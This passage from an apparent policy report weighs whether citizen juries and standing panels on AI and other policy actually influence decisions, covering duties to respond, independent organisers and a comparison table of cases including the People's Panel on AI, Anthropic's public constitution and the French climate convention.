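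Claims of slow influence are hard to test because almost any outcome can count as evidence for them. A jury's supporters can claim the credit if a government adopts its recommendation ten years later, or say that ten years wasn't long enough if it doesn't. Organisers could make the claim testable by writing down at the start what they expect to change and by when. They could also keep a copy of the government's existing plans, so that an outsider could later see which ideas were new.

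Slow influence is also less useful in AI than in medicine. A severely ill patient in 2022 could still benefit from an argument that a group of citizens made in 2008. If a jury's advice on releasing a certain kind of model takes even three years to reach a minister, developers may have released several generations of such models by then.

### Do the safeguards work?

A duty to respond is probably the most popular remedy. Giraudet (2022) and other researchers who observed the French convention called for stronger commitments about what happens to an assembly's proposals. One of them had sat on the convention's governing committee.

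France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body that hosted the climate convention, has since published a grid showing what became of each point citizens raised during two days of public deliberation. One point, which seven of them had voted for, concerned fighting climate change in an economy that encourages people to consume too much. The grid marks it as broadly taken up and lists the passages where it appears. AISI could do the same for a jury's recommendations in a few days. The People's Panel didn't get even this kind of record, which proves only that somebody read the advice and wrote some of it into a report.

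The strongest duty to respond may be the one in Belgium's German-speaking community. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent council of 24 citizens. The council, rather than officials, chooses topics for separate assemblies drawn by lottery, and it monitors what politicians do with the assemblies' recommendations. Politicians must discuss the recommendations with the citizens and justify any they reject. But the community has only about 80,000 people, and there is still little evidence on how many of its policies would have been different without the council.

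Independent organisers are the second common safeguard. They make it harder for officials to rig the question or the choice of witnesses, but they don't make officials listen. The People's Panel had an outside lottery, facilitators and evaluator, but the government had no obligation to it. OpenAI ran its 2025 survey itself, so it could have steered the answers, but it changed its Model Spec as a result. Ideally, a body with the power to act would commission the exercise, commit to replying and have someone else run it.

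The record of standing panels is mixed. NICE's council lasted long enough to influence a set of principles, but it existed only for as long as NICE wanted it. The Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI, based at Manchester Metropolitan University, trains residents to question organisations about the AI systems they plan to use. *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow* (Kaleem, 2024) reports that Manchester City Council was the first organisation to adopt the panel, and that the panel has helped the council consider the role of AI in its services. The panel found new members at five roadshows in the north of the city. These probably reached people who would have ignored a letter, but the members volunteered, so they aren't a random sample. The university's account doesn't mention any project that the council changed or dropped because of the panel.

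A law could protect a standing panel even if AISI no longer wanted it. The law could also require AISI to reply to the panel's recommendations within, say, three months, and let the panel choose some of its own questions. These rules would make it embarrassing for AISI to do nothing. They would also avoid the objections to binding assemblies, because AISI could still reject every recommendation.

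The table applies the four checks to the main cases. Participation led Anthropic and OpenAI to make changes even though they had not promised in advance to reply, but they were under no pressure to do anything they disliked.

| Case | Who set the question? | Reply promised beforehand? | Reasons for each rejection? | Any decision traceable to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | A campaign group | No | No official response found | None found |
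| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and CIP, though participants added statements | None found | No | Yes, a principle on disability rights |
| OpenAI's ten teams, 2023 | OpenAI and the teams | No, and not binding | No | A new team at OpenAI, but no known rule |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | None found | For the main ones | Yes, changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta's forums, from 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Only that the results would inform its work | None found | None found |
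| French climate convention, 2019–20 | The government set the target, and members chose the measures | Yes, "without filter" | The government commented on measures, but members were dissatisfied | Yes, though the counts conflict |
| European panel, 2026 | The Commission | Only that the results would inform its work | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| NICE Citizens Council, 2002–15 | NICE | NICE considered its reports | On some major questions, such as the rule of rescue | Yes, principles in NICE's guide |
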